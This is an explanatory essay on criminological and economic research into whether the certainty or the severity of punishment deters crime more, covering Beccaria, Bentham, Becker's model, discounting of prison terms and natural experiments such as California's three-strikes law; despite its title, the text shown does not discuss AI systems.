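# Certainty versus severity of punishment as deterrents, for people and for AI systems

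## What certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment mean

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. For example, someone who would otherwise steal a car leaves it alone for fear of being punished, so nobody has to be arrested, tried or imprisoned. A government can try to deter more crime by raising the chance that offenders get caught or by making the penalty harsher, and writers on punishment have argued for more than 250 years over which does more. Most reviews of the evidence favour raising the chance of getting caught. Daniel Nagin states this more precisely in *Deterrence* (2017), where he writes that the certainty of apprehension is a more effective deterrent than the severity of the legal consequences that follow. Apprehension means arrest, which is only the first step towards a sanction, and Nagin refined an older principle by limiting it to that step.

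Nagin is explicit that the certainty of being caught deters people only if it leads to something distasteful. An arrest with no unpleasant consequence would give nobody a reason to hold back. The consequence has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but it may be much less than draconian. A looser version of the claim circulates among policymakers. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's earlier work by NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, tells lawmakers that the certainty of being caught deters people and the fear of being punished does not. That cannot be quite right, since it leaves out the consequence that gives people a reason to avoid being caught.

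### Beccaria and Bentham

The idea that certainty deters more than severity long predates any data on it. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that people hope to escape. He reasoned that people dread even a slight evil if they cannot avoid it, while hope makes them fear a much greater one less. He also thought that a man who already faces a terrible penalty will commit further crimes to avoid it. He believed that people grow used to cruelty, so that after a hundred years of harsh punishments the breaking wheel frightens them no more than prison once did.

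Beccaria added that laws which are too cruel end in impunity, because no society can go on enforcing them. If so, making punishment more severe can make it less certain. *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 1998) reports a modern parallel. H. Laurence Ross reviewed campaigns against drunk driving and concluded that harsher penalties commonly fail because judges and juries who find them excessive refuse to convict.

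Beccaria held that the harm of a punishment should exceed the good the offender expects from the crime, taking into account how certain the punishment is, and he called anything beyond that tyrannical. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham put the same idea in numbers in *The Rationale of Punishment*, published in English in 1830 but based on manuscripts from the mid-1770s. If a crime brings a profit of £10 and the offender has a one in two chance of being punished, a £10 penalty deters him only as much as a certain penalty of £5, so the penalty must rise to £20 to match the profit. Bentham's general rule is that punishment must be larger the less certain it is, and larger still if it lacks "proximity", his word for swiftness.

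Beccaria and Bentham are usually cited together as founders of the theory, but their claims differ slightly. Bentham's arithmetic implies that a certain loss of £10, an even chance of losing £20 and a one-in-ten chance of losing £100 all deter a person equally. Certainty and severity trade off at a fixed rate, so a state could use whichever cost less. Beccaria thought people respond more to the certain £10. Gary Becker's economic model of crime (1968) later formalized the trade-off, and much of the empirical work in effect tries to measure the rate at which real people trade one for the other.

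Bentham and Beccaria also disagreed about how much offenders calculate. Bentham insisted that everyone calculates when something important is at stake, though with varying accuracy, and he hesitated to exempt even the mad. Beccaria thought people commit most serious crimes in sudden passion, when punishment seems remote and unlikely.

### The three terms

Certainty is the probability that a sanction follows an offence. Severity is how bad that sanction is for the person who receives it, and it rises with the length of a sentence or the size of a fine. Bentham pointed out that the same nominal penalty can be more severe for one person than for another, since a fine that a rich man would not feel could ruin a poor one. Swiftness, also called celerity or immediacy, is how soon the sanction follows the offence. All three influence a would-be offender through his beliefs about them, which may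 be wrong.

Swiftness has received the least attention of the three, though both founders cared about it. Beccaria argued that a short interval links crime and punishment in the mind, so that the tempting thought of the crime also brings up the thought of the punishment. Bentham agreed that delay weakens the impression, and added that it gives the offender more chances to escape, which makes punishment less certain. Most modern theories leave swiftness out. Nagin attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring it and partly to an ambiguity in the theory. Delay makes a fine lighter, because anyone would rather pay later, but it can make a prison term worse for someone who reasonably wants to get it over with. A prison term is also spread over time, which makes it hard to say when the punishment happens.

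### Certainty as a chain of probabilities

Between an offence and a prison cell stand several decisions by different people, and the certainty of imprisonment is the product of the probabilities at each:

P(imprisoned) = P(caught) × P(convicted if caught) × P(imprisoned if convicted)

This example uses three stages: arrest, conviction and imprisonment. Nagin adds a separate stage for prosecution. Suppose 20 per cent of burglaries lead to an arrest, 50 per cent of arrests to a conviction, and 40 per cent of convictions to prison. With these invented figures, 1,000 burglaries lead to 200 arrests, 100 convictions and 40 prison sentences. The certainty of apprehension is therefore 20 per cent, and the certainty of imprisonment is 4 per cent. In ordinary speech, people call both "the certainty of punishment", so a claim about certainty is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

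Raising any one of the three probabilities by a quarter increases the number who go to prison from 40 to 50. The three changes would deter equally if burglars minded only prison, but an arrest can also bring censure from friends and family and the loss of a job or a reputation, whatever a court later decides. Criminologists call these consequences informal sanctions, and Nagin thinks they may be far greater than the formal ones. Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called the deterrent effect of informal sanctions "fear of arrest". Suppose that a burglar loses 10 units of whatever he cares about if he is arrested, another 10 if he is convicted and another 50 if he is imprisoned.

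| Change | Arrested | Convicted | Imprisoned | Average cost per burglary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 40 | 5.00 |
| Chance of arrest, 0.20 to 0.25 | 250 | 125 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Chance of conviction, 0.50 to 0.625 | 200 | 125 | 50 | 5.75 |
| Chance of prison, 0.40 to 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 5.50 |

The expected penalty for a burglary rises by 25 per cent in the first case, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. A higher chance of arrest makes every later stage more likely, whereas a higher chance of prison after conviction affects only the last stage. The sizes of these increases depend entirely on the invented penalties, but any penalty that comes from arrest itself will increase the effect of a higher chance of arrest relative to changes at later stages.

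This is why Nagin narrowed the principle. The research that supports certainty is almost all about the chance of being caught. He says the evidence from policing and surveys does not address laws that make prison more likely after arrest, such as mandatory minimum sentences. NIJ describes the same gap as "no evidence" that deterrence grows with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment. That wording could be misread as a finding that deterrence does not grow, which nobody has shown.

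### Deterrence, incapacitation and the present level of punishment

Punishment can reduce crime in ways that don't depend on a threat, and the literature distinguishes three effects. General deterrence is crime prevented because people at large face the threat of punishment. Specific deterrence is the effect of being punished on a person's own later offending. Incapacitation is crime prevented because the offender is locked up and cannot commit it, regardless of whether anyone fears punishment.

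The evidence for specific deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nagin, reviewing studies of reoffending with Francis Cullen and Cheryl Lero Jonson, concluded that prison, compared with sanctions such as probation, either has no effect on later crime or slightly increases it. Prison does incapacitate people, but incapacitation begins only after a threat has failed, and it needs more prisoners to prevent more crime. General deterrence avoids this because a threat that works prevents both the crime and the punishment. Incapacitation also prevents less crime as a sentence goes on, because people age out of crime. Among released American prisoners, those aged 40 or over had a three-year rearrest rate for violent crime 56 per cent below that of prisoners aged 24 or under.

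The absolute effect of deterrence is the difference in crime between having some threat of punishment and having practically none. Few people dispute that it is large. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. According to Johannes Andenaes, robbery and other street crime rose sharply and at once, while fraud, whose deterrence depends less on visible police, changed less. In *Crime Rates, Sanction Levels, and Constraints on Prison Population* (1978), Nagin cites both this case and that of Montreal, which came close to riot when its police went on strike.

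Legislators almost never face that choice. They decide whether to add two years to a ten-year sentence or a hundred officers to a force of a thousand, so they need to know the incremental (or "marginal") effect, which is the change in crime from a change in the present level. Economists often express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for a one per cent change in certainty or severity. A large absolute effect implies that increments matter somewhere between zero and the present level, but not necessarily at the present level. For example, two curves of crime against sentence length could start at the same height and cross again at today's sentence. If one is a straight line, a longer sentence keeps reducing crime at the same rate. If the other drops steeply and then flattens, today's sentence prevents just as much crime as on the straight line, but a longer one prevents very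 little more. Nagin reads the evidence on prison terms as closer to the flattening curve. His 1998 review also cautioned, though people often miss this, that a weak response to raising a penalty does not imply a weak response to cutting it, because the curve may be steeper below the present level.

### Why comparing states did not settle the matter

Sustained attempts to measure deterrence began only in the 1960s, and most of them compared American states. Researchers measured certainty as prison admissions divided by reported crimes and severity as the median time prisoners served, then checked whether states with more of either had less crime. Many used the same 1960 data. Jack Gibbs found in 1968 that homicide was lower where imprisonment was more likely and where terms were longer. Charles Tittle, Charles Logan and others extended the comparison to the other serious crimes. They generally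 found less crime where imprisonment was more likely, but they found a link with time served only for homicide. Isaac Ehrlich's 1973 study, which used more elaborate statistics, was the exception in finding that both mattered for every type of crime. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) summarises this first wave as consistently linking certainty to lower crime but generally finding no such link for severity.

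That looks like Beccaria vindicated. The trouble is that the same pattern could appear if nobody had been deterred at all.

Crime affects punishment as well as the other way round. Imagine a state whose police and courts can secure 1,000 convictions a year and no more. With 10,000 crimes the chance of conviction is 10 per cent, and with 20,000 it is 5 per cent. Put two such states side by side and the one with less crime has the more certain punishment, purely because its courts are less crowded. Nagin set the problem out in two equations, where C is the crime rate, S the clearance rate (roughly, the share of crimes the police solve) and T the average sentence:

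C = a + bS + eT

S = c + dC

The deterrent effect of clearances is b. Suppose b is zero and d is negative because more crime overwhelms the police. As sentences vary from state to state, crime varies too, and clearances are lower where crime is higher. The observed points all fall on the second line, which slopes downwards. A researcher who mistakes it for the first line will report a negative b and wrongly conclude that clearances deter crime.

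Separating the two lines statistically requires something that changes punishment but has no direct effect on crime. Ehrlich's candidates included the share of young men in the population, average schooling and unemployment. It is very hard to believe that the share of young men affects how a state punishes but not how much crime it has. Walter Vandaele redid the analysis without those assumptions, relying only on the previous year's police spending, and the results held for property crime but not for violent crime. Nagin doubted that assumption too, and his own analysis suggested that the link between crime and imprisonment was easier to explain as crime lowering punishment than as punishment lowering crime.

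Errors in counting crime create a similar illusion. Suppose two states each have 1,000 burglaries and send 50 burglars to prison, but one records all the burglaries and the other only half. The second state appears to have half the crime and twice the certainty of punishment (10 per cent against 5), because recorded crimes are the numerator of the crime rate and the denominator of certainty. Severity, measured by time served, isn't calculated from the crime count, so this error favours certainty in the studies that seemed to show it deters more than severity.

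They also mixed deterrence with incapacitation. A state that imprisons more burglars per burglary has more burglars behind bars, so its crime rate would be lower even if no one outside prison had heard of the penalty. A National Academy of Sciences panel that included Nagin reviewed the literature in 1978 and concluded only that the evidence favoured the existence of deterrence over its absence.

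### Prisoners per head

A second wave of studies in the 1990s followed states over time, which removed some of the stable differences between them. But these researchers gave up separating certainty from severity and related crime to the number of prisoners per head of population. That number measures neither. If conditions hold steady for long enough, as Nagin showed, it settles at

I = C × P × T

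where C is now crimes per head, P the probability that a crime leads to prison, and T the average time served. With 100 crimes per 100,000 people, a one-in-ten chance of prison and terms of one year, there are 10 prisoners per 100,000. Double the terms and there are 20. Double the chance of prison instead and there are also 20, so the figure cannot tell a state with likely, short sentences from one with unlikely, long ones. Crime itself is in the formula too. If the doubled chance of prison frightened enough people to halve the crime rate, the prison population would go back to 10, and a study of prisoners per head would register no change in punishment at all.

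Durlauf and Nagin's objection is more basic than any statistical one. No legislature sets the number of prisoners directly; it sets rules about who goes to prison and for how long, and the number results from those rules. The estimates from this second wave range from no effect at current levels of imprisonment to an elasticity of −0.4, meaning 0.4 per cent less crime for one per cent more prisoners, and all of them combine deterrence with incapacitation. Steven Levitt came closest to a clean test in 1996, using court orders that forced states to relieve overcrowded prisons. Crime rose afterwards, but releasing people already in prison is different from changing the next offender's chance of punishment or sentence, and the rise could have come entirely from the people released.

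## What the rational-choice model of crime predicts

Researchers who compared states tried to measure how offenders weigh certainty against severity, but their data did not show why one should count for more. An economic theory from the same years offers a reason. In *Crime and Punishment*, Gary Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits a crime if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money another way. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Becker denied that this required anyone to have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly.

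### Becker's equation

Becker wrote the value of a crime to the person considering it as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the offender's gain from the crime, in money and satisfaction. The probability of conviction is p, so certainty here covers both arrest and conviction. The punishment, f, is measured in money, with a prison term counted as the fine that would hurt him equally. The utility function, U, measures how well off he is with a given amount of money. If he is convicted, he ends up with Y − f; otherwise he keeps all of Y. His expected utility, EU, is the average of the utilities of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

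Raising p or f makes the crime less attractive. To see which does more, we have to compare equal percentage changes, because the units are arbitrary (one more hour in prison is a "unit" of severity too). The percentage change in EU for a one per cent rise in each is

for p: −p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / EU

for f: −p × f × U′(Y − f) / EU

where U′ is the slope of U, the extra utility from one more pound. The number of crimes in this model depends on EU, so whichever change lowers EU more also prevents more crime. Cancelling what the two expressions share, certainty has the larger effect if

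[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average value of a pound between Y − f and Y. The right side is the value of a pound to someone who has just paid the penalty.

Whether certainty or severity has the larger effect depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-averse person values each extra pound less than the one before, so a pound matters most to him after he has paid the fine, and severity has the larger effect. A risk-neutral person values every pound equally, so certainty and severity are interchangeable, as in Bentham's arithmetic. Certainty has the larger effect only for a risk-seeking person, who values each extra pound more than the last and would rather take an even chance of £200 or nothing than a sure £100.

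Suppose a crime brings in £100, the chance of conviction is 20 per cent and the fine is £64. The table shows the guaranteed sum that each of three hypothetical offenders would value as much as committing the crime. A lower sum means stronger deterrence.

| Offender | Now | Chance of conviction up a quarter, to 25% | Fine up a quarter, to £80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (U is the square root of money) | £84.64 | £81.00 | £79.11 |
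| Risk-neutral (U is money itself) | £87.20 | £84.00 | £84.00 |
| Risk-seeking (U is the square of money) | £90.88 | £88.45 | £89.89 |

Becker knew that judges and lawyers generally thought certainty mattered more than severity, and he remarked that no prominent theory explained why. His own theory fit that belief only if offenders were risk-seeking, at least over the range of punishments they faced, so he concluded that they were. He also cited two early analyses of seven felonies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the punishment. Those analyses used the kind of state data whose errors make certainty look more effective. Becker had no separate measure of offenders' attitudes to risk, so his claim that they are risk-seeking depends on the finding he used it to explain.

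An odd consequence of the model is that risk-seeking offenders would earn less from crime, at the margin, than they could from safer legal work, because people who enjoy a gamble accept a lower average return for the chance to take it.

### Rare detection and very high fines

Becker's main question was how much a state should spend on enforcement. He added up what crime costs society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

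O is the number of crimes, D the harm they do minus the offenders' gains, and C the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment, where b is the cost to society of each pound's worth of punishment the offender suffers. For a fine, b is about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is more than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

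If offenders are risk-neutral, deterrence depends only on p × f, the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty. The state can then halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty, and have the same number of crimes with fewer police and courts. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, illustrate the saving with a four-year sentence and a 30 per cent chance of being caught, assuming that everyone caught goes to prison. A five-year sentence with a 24 per cent chance gives the same expected term of 1.2 years per crime, so deterrence and the prison bill stay the same while the police bill falls. The state can repeat this step until it reaches the longest sentence the law allows. If offenders are risk-averse, the case for doing so is stronger, because each step also reduces crime.

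Becker is usually associated with the policy of catching very few people and punishing them enormously, and his equation does recommend a chance of conviction close to zero when the punishment is a fine. Fines cost society almost nothing, so the state can always raise them enough to make up for a lower chance of conviction, whatever offenders' attitude to risk. When the punishment is prison and offenders are risk-seeking, as Becker believed they were, cutting certainty and raising severity in proportion produces more crime, and the best policy generally combines moderate certainty with moderate severity.

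But people can't pay unlimited fines. Becker cited a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines. He accepted that the state has to add prison or other penalties when the harm exceeds what an offender owns, and prison brings back the costs that fines avoid. He also allowed that juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, the problem Ross found with drink-driving laws. Convictions then become more expensive as penalties rise, which can cancel the saving on police. Another objection was that the policy is unfair, because it ruins a few offenders and lets the rest go free. A society that minds this inequality has another reason to keep the certainty of punishment high.

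Becker also corrected Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. The rule holds if the chance of conviction is fixed and the state chooses only the penalty. A state that chooses both will often want to raise both for more harmful crimes, which justify more police work and harsher sentences. In Becker's figures for seven American felonies, the more serious ones had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

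### Why penalties have to rise with the crime

So far the model covers one crime at a time. But offenders also choose how much to steal and whether to leave a witness alive, and very harsh penalties can push them toward the more serious crime. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, George Stigler (1970) used the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to commit a lesser crime instead of a greater one. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. If it executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has already committed the assault faces no further penalty for killing.

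In Becker's equation, too, EU always rises with Y if p and f stay the same whatever the size of the theft. A risk-neutral thief who faces a one-in-ten chance of a £1,000 fine has an expected penalty of £100. Stealing £50 loses him £50 on average and stealing £5,000 gains him £4,900, so the fine deters only the smaller theft. Stigler concluded that expected penalties must rise with the offender's expected gain, so that a bigger crime never brings a net gain over a smaller one. This rules out giving every crime the maximum sentence, even if prison cost nothing.

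Raising the certainty of punishment can also weaken deterrence. Stigler pointed out that the police could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent people were charged and convicted. But convicting the innocent encourages crime, because honest people then also risk punishment. Deterrence depends on how much committing the crime raises the risk of conviction. If a burglar has a 10 per cent chance of conviction and an innocent neighbour has a 2 per cent chance, committing the burglary adds only 8 percentage points.

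### Discounting a long sentence

Becker's conclusion that offenders like risk depends on measuring severity in money. Legislators set sentences in years, and f is the money equivalent of those years to the person serving them. If doubling the years less than doubles f, longer sentences will look like a weak deterrent even when the offender is neutral about risk. Becker described the cost of imprisonment as a discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom, but he compared p with f without addressing how f grows with the sentence.

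Polinsky and Shavell represent the total disutility of s years in prison to the prisoner as d(s), so the expected disutility of punishment is p × d(s), where p is the chance of imprisonment. Doubling p always doubles this product, but doubling the sentence does so only if each year is as bad as the last. If prison becomes harder to bear with time, perhaps because separation from family hurts more and more, doubling the sentence deters more than doubling p. If prisoners get used to prison, or if people considering a crime care less about years far in the future, doubling p deters more.

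Suppose each year in prison costs one unit when it happens, and the offender multiplies the cost by 0.8 for each year he has to look ahead. A five-year sentence then costs him

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36

The next five years add only 1.10, bringing the total for a ten-year sentence to 4.46. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore raises the expected penalty by 33 per cent, while doubling the chance of capture raises it by 100 per cent if everyone captured goes to prison. Even a sentence that never ended would amount to only 5 units for him, about 12 per cent more than ten years.

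A factor of 0.8 corresponds to an annual discount rate of 25 per cent, the rate in one of Polinsky and Shavell's own examples. At 10 per cent, they calculate, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it 62 per cent worse for the offender, so even fairly patient people respond more to certainty. They note that many criminologists think offenders focus more on the present than most people do, and add that such people should be more likely to turn to crime anyway, since a distant punishment matters less to them. The size of certainty's advantage depends on how steeply actual offenders discount the future, which is an empirical question.

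The advantage of certainty also depends on how long sentences already are. With the same discount factor of 0.8, going from one year in prison to two raises the expected discounted penalty by 80 per cent, nearly as much as doubling the chance of capture. A person who discounts steeply may therefore respond strongly to longer sentences where sentences are short, but hardly at all where they are already long.

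Polinsky and Shavell still call someone who discounts in this way a "risk preferrer" in imprisonment, because he would prefer an even chance of eight or twelve years in prison to a certain ten years. The label describes only how he ranks prison sentences, and he may be as averse to risk with money as anyone else.

Discounting also undermines the case for rare, severe punishment. If the state doubles a five-year sentence that carries a 20 per cent chance of capture, it can cut that chance only to about 15 per cent and still deter this offender equally. It spends less on police, but the average time served per crime rises from 1.0 years to 1.5. The state pays for all of that time, including the distant years that hardly deter him. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sentences below the maximum may be best when offenders discount the future more heavily than the state does.

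### A cost that comes with the arrest

Another explanation is that the arrest itself does harm, such as the loss of a job, that does not grow with the sentence. This explanation assumes neither a taste for risk nor impatience. Becker left this harm out of his equation, though he noted in passing that one could add the harm from arrests and trials that don't end in conviction.

If the arrest itself adds 2 units of loss to the earlier example, and everyone arrested still goes to prison, the total loss from being caught rises from 3.36 to 5.36 for a five-year sentence and from 4.46 to 6.46 for a ten-year sentence.

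| Assumption | Cost with 5 years | Cost with 10 years | Effect of doubling the sentence | Effect of doubling the chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no cost of arrest | 5.00 | 10.00 | +100% | +100% |
| Cost of arrest only | 7.00 | 12.00 | +71% | +100% |
| Discounting only | 3.36 | 4.46 | +33% | +100% |
| Both | 5.36 | 6.46 | +21% | +100% |

Polinsky and Shavell give a related example in which the first year in prison carries a disutility of 200 and each later year 10. They suggest that humiliation and brutality may do most of their harm early, and that the stigma comes mainly from having been in prison at all. With a 50 per cent chance of imprisonment, lengthening a ten-year sentence by a fifth raises the expected disutility from 145 to 155. Raising the chance of imprisonment by a fifth instead, to 60 per cent, raises it to 174.

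Their initial cost comes from going to prison, though, while the 2 units above come from arrest, and the difference matters for policy. If only half of those arrested are imprisoned, then with discounting and a five-year sentence, an arrest costs 2 + 0.5 × 3.36 = 3.68 on average. Doubling the sentence raises that average by 15 per cent, and imprisoning everyone arrested raises it by 46 per cent. Doubling the chance of arrest still doubles the expected cost of the crime. If the 2 units came from imprisonment instead, imprisoning everyone arrested would also double the expected cost.

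Fines could help to separate these explanations. If offenders like risk, they should respond more to the chance of a fine than to its size. If discounting is the only explanation, the chance and size of a fine due immediately should matter equally, because there is no delay to discount. If arrest itself deters offenders, apart from the punishment that follows, chance should again matter more than size, but only where enforcing the fine involves something like an arrest.

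### Do certainty and severity only work together?

Some researchers reject the ranking itself. Silvia Mendes and Michael McDonald (2001), in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, argue that arrest, conviction and sentence deter only in combination. The expected punishment is the product of the three, so it falls to zero if any one of them does. They therefore object to studies that give each component its own separate term and add the terms up:

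crime rate = a + b × arrest rate + c × conviction rate + e × average sentence

Mendes and McDonald argue that studies misstate the theory when they add its components instead of multiplying them, so it is unsurprising that such studies fail to find an effect of severity. They collected 39 analyses from 33 studies. Of the 24 analyses that multiplied the components, 15 found that severity reduced crime, compared with only two of the 15 that added them.

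Mendes and McDonald are right that the components multiply, as Becker, Polinsky and Shavell all assume, but the components need not matter equally. In the discounting example, the expected penalty is also a product, yet doubling one factor raises it three times as much as doubling the other. Mendes and McDonald also claim that if severity has no effect, it makes no difference whether the state punishes the people it convicts. This confuses the absolute effect of punishment with the incremental effect of more punishment. Even if a tenth year in prison deters nobody, the first nine may still deter people.

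Their case against additive equations is also weaker than it looks. The sentence variable measures time served by people who were convicted, so the equation doesn't describe, as they read it, a state that imprisons people whether or not it has convicted them. If the true effect is a product of certainty and severity, an extra year deters more in states with high conviction rates than in states with low ones. An additive equation estimates roughly the average of those effects. The estimate may be imprecise, but the average isn't zero. Nine of the 24 analyses in their preferred form found no severity effect either.

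Mendes and McDonald compared the two forms by reanalysing 1970 figures for 31 or 32 American states. Scott Decker and Carol Kohfeld had used the same figures in 1990 and found an effect of certainty but none of severity. Mendes and McDonald replaced time served with the expected punishment per crime, which averaged about six days in prison for a burglary and about three for a larceny. This measure had a clear negative relationship with robbery and burglary, and with larceny too once they dropped the separate certainty measures.

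They calculated expected punishment by dividing by the number of crimes, so errors in counting crime could produce this relationship without any deterrence. To address this, they added the inverse of the number of crimes as a control, and the result survived. But that control is built from the number of crimes, which they were trying to explain, so the result is hard to interpret as deterrence. A version using logarithms is more persuasive because it multiplies the components without dividing the sentence by crimes. In that version, longer time served was associated with less robbery and burglary, but not with less larceny.

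Mendes, in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, argues that certainty's greater deterrent effect could be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Her own estimates follow the usual ranking. A one per cent higher arrest rate was associated with 1.87 per cent less robbery, a one per cent higher conviction rate among those arrested with 0.96 per cent less, and one per cent more time served with 0.68 per cent less. The corresponding figures for burglary were 0.52, 0.47 and 0.31 per cent.

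She then points out that the arrest rate is arrests divided by crimes and the conviction rate is convictions divided by arrests, so the number of arrests is the numerator of one and the denominator of the other. Subtracting 0.96 from 1.87 leaves a net effect of about 0.91 for robbery (she prints 0.924), and the same subtraction for burglary leaves only 0.05, well below the effect of time served. The arithmetic is correct apart from that slip, but the net figure describes a state that makes more arrests without convicting more people, so its conviction rate falls. We would expect those extra arrests to deter less. The original estimates of 1.87 and 0.52 are more relevant to a government deciding whether to hire detectives, which would normally want to know what happens if arrests rise and the same share of them lead to conviction.

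Mendes also re-estimated the equation with the numbers of arrests, convictions and crimes as separate variables. Arrests and convictions no longer had a detectable effect, while time served still did. But this puts the number of crimes on both sides of the equation. The crime rate is crimes divided by population, so once the number of crimes is held fixed, only population can vary. The new coefficients therefore reflect which states have more people for a given number of robberies, and they can't show that arrests fail to deter.

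Her underlying suspicion is still reasonable, because errors in counting crime bias these results toward the arrest rate too. An estimate as large as 1.87 should probably not be taken at face value. The data are not enough to establish either that certainty matters more than severity or that the two matter equally.

Mendes also argues that risk is an individual attitude with no place in studies of whole states. But an attitude shared by most potential offenders will affect the totals, and so would discounting. She mentions discounting and stigma as rival explanations for the ranking, but her argument is mainly about risk. To support equal weights, she quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces one chance in 100 of a year in prison or one in 1,000 of ten years. If each year in prison counts as one unit, the expected penalty without discounting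 is 0.01 units either way. With an annual discount factor of 0.8, the expected penalty from the ten-year threat falls to about 0.0045. If the arrest itself adds 2 units, the expected penalties are 0.03 for the likelier, shorter sentence and about 0.0065 for the other, a difference of more than four times.

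## Natural experiments with longer sentences

Researchers comparing states could not tell whether a burglar had stopped for fear of prison or because he was already in a cell. Later researchers looked for laws that lengthened the sentence for some people but not for others much like them. These studies are called natural experiments because a law or a court, not the researcher, decides who faces the longer sentence. Incapacitation can still affect the results, since longer sentences eventually keep more offenders locked up. Some researchers avoid this problem by following people who are free and who differ mainly in the sentence they would face next time. Others look at the first few years after a law takes effect, when most of the people it applies to would have been in prison under the old law too, so an early fall in crime should come from the threat of a longer sentence.

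*Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity* (von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues, 1999) reviewed British and American research and found that crime rates were linked considerably less strongly to the severity of punishment than to its certainty. Estimates from natural experiments vary more than that finding suggests. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) reports that the elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length ranges from −0.06 to −0.74 in the most prominent studies, which means that making sentences 10 per cent longer would prevent between 0.6 and 7.4 per cent of crimes.

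### California's third strike

California's three-strikes law of 1994 counts each conviction for a serious or violent felony as a strike. One strike doubles the sentence for the next felony. Under the original law, a person with two strikes received 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one, and had to serve at least 20 years.

Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, studied 1,447 people who left California prisons in 1994 after being tried twice for offences that counted as strikes under the state's three-strikes law. Of these, 974 had two strikes, and 473 had only one because one of their trials had ended in conviction for a lesser crime. Helland and Tabarrok argued that this difference was largely luck, since it depended on factors like the quality of a witness or the prosecutor's willingness to make a deal. After release, the police arrested the two-strike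 group less often. Nagin gives the difference as about 20 per cent, though it is nearer 15 in the study's main regression. In Illinois and New York, which had no such law, people with equivalent records showed no difference in arrests, as we would expect if the California result came from the threat of a third strike.

The effect is small for such a large threat. Helland and Tabarrok put a typical third-strike term at 22 years, against about 64 months for a second strike. If arrests fall by 15 per cent when the sentence quadruples, the elasticity is about −0.12. Lee and McCrary divide a 20 per cent fall by a 300 per cent rise and get about −0.07. (The two methods give different answers because the change is so big.)

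California's three-strikes law is also expensive. Helland and Tabarrok found that imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably costs far more than the avoided crimes are worth. In mid-2010 California held 8,647 people on third-strike terms, at a cost of about $400 million a year. If the law quadruples their time in prison, about $300 million of that pays for the extra years. That $300 million would have raised police spending in the state by 1.9 per cent. At an elasticity of −0.35, which Jonathan Klick and Tabarrok took from research on policing, the increase would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year.

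The main weakness is that the two groups were not quite alike. People in the two-strike group had averaged 7.6 earlier arrests, against 8.5 in the other group, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. They may have offended less after release because they had always offended less. The opposite bias is also possible, though the arrest records suggest otherwise. Prosecutors may refuse to bargain with people who look dangerous, which would put worse offenders in the two-strike group and hide some of the deterrence.

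Nearly all of the difference was also in drug crime. People with two strikes had 31 per cent fewer drug arrests but only 0.3 per cent fewer arrests for the serious violent and property crimes in the FBI's index. The estimate for index crimes has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a moderate effect on serious crime remains possible. The fall in drug arrests may not mean fewer drug sales overall, because other dealers may have taken over these dealers' customers.

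Radha Iyengar (2008) reported a similar elasticity, about −0.10, in a working paper, but the estimate rests on a misreading of the law. Iyengar assumed that once someone had a first strike, any later felony counted as another. On that reading, someone who committed a burglary and then a theft would have two strikes, while someone who committed the same crimes in the reverse order would have only one. In fact, only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, regardless of order, so both people would face the same threat of punishment.

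### Turning 18

In Florida, juvenile courts handle most crimes committed before a person's 18th birthday and adult courts handle those committed after it. Adult courts are harsher and, in particular, lock people up for longer. Lee and McCrary reasoned that wages, maturity and the skill of the police all change gradually with age, so a sudden drop in offending at 18 would have to be a response to the harsher courts. Using the exact dates of birth and offence for felony arrests between 1995 and 2002, they followed about 64,000 people who were first arrested before they turned 17.

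They found that the odds of offending fell by about 1.8 per cent at 18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error excludes a fall of 11 per cent or more. To turn this into an elasticity, they had to model how young offenders weigh the future. The strongest response to sentence length that fitted their results was an elasticity of −0.13. The model also implied that these teenagers discount the future so steeply that they see little difference between a long term and a short one.

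Adult courts did prevent crime in Florida, but through incapacitation rather than deterrence. Of those arrested just before turning 18, 17.9 per cent were arrested again within 30 days, compared with 8.4 per cent of those arrested just after, because more of the older group were behind bars. Since this effect appears within a month, researchers who use yearly figures can easily mistake it for deterrence.

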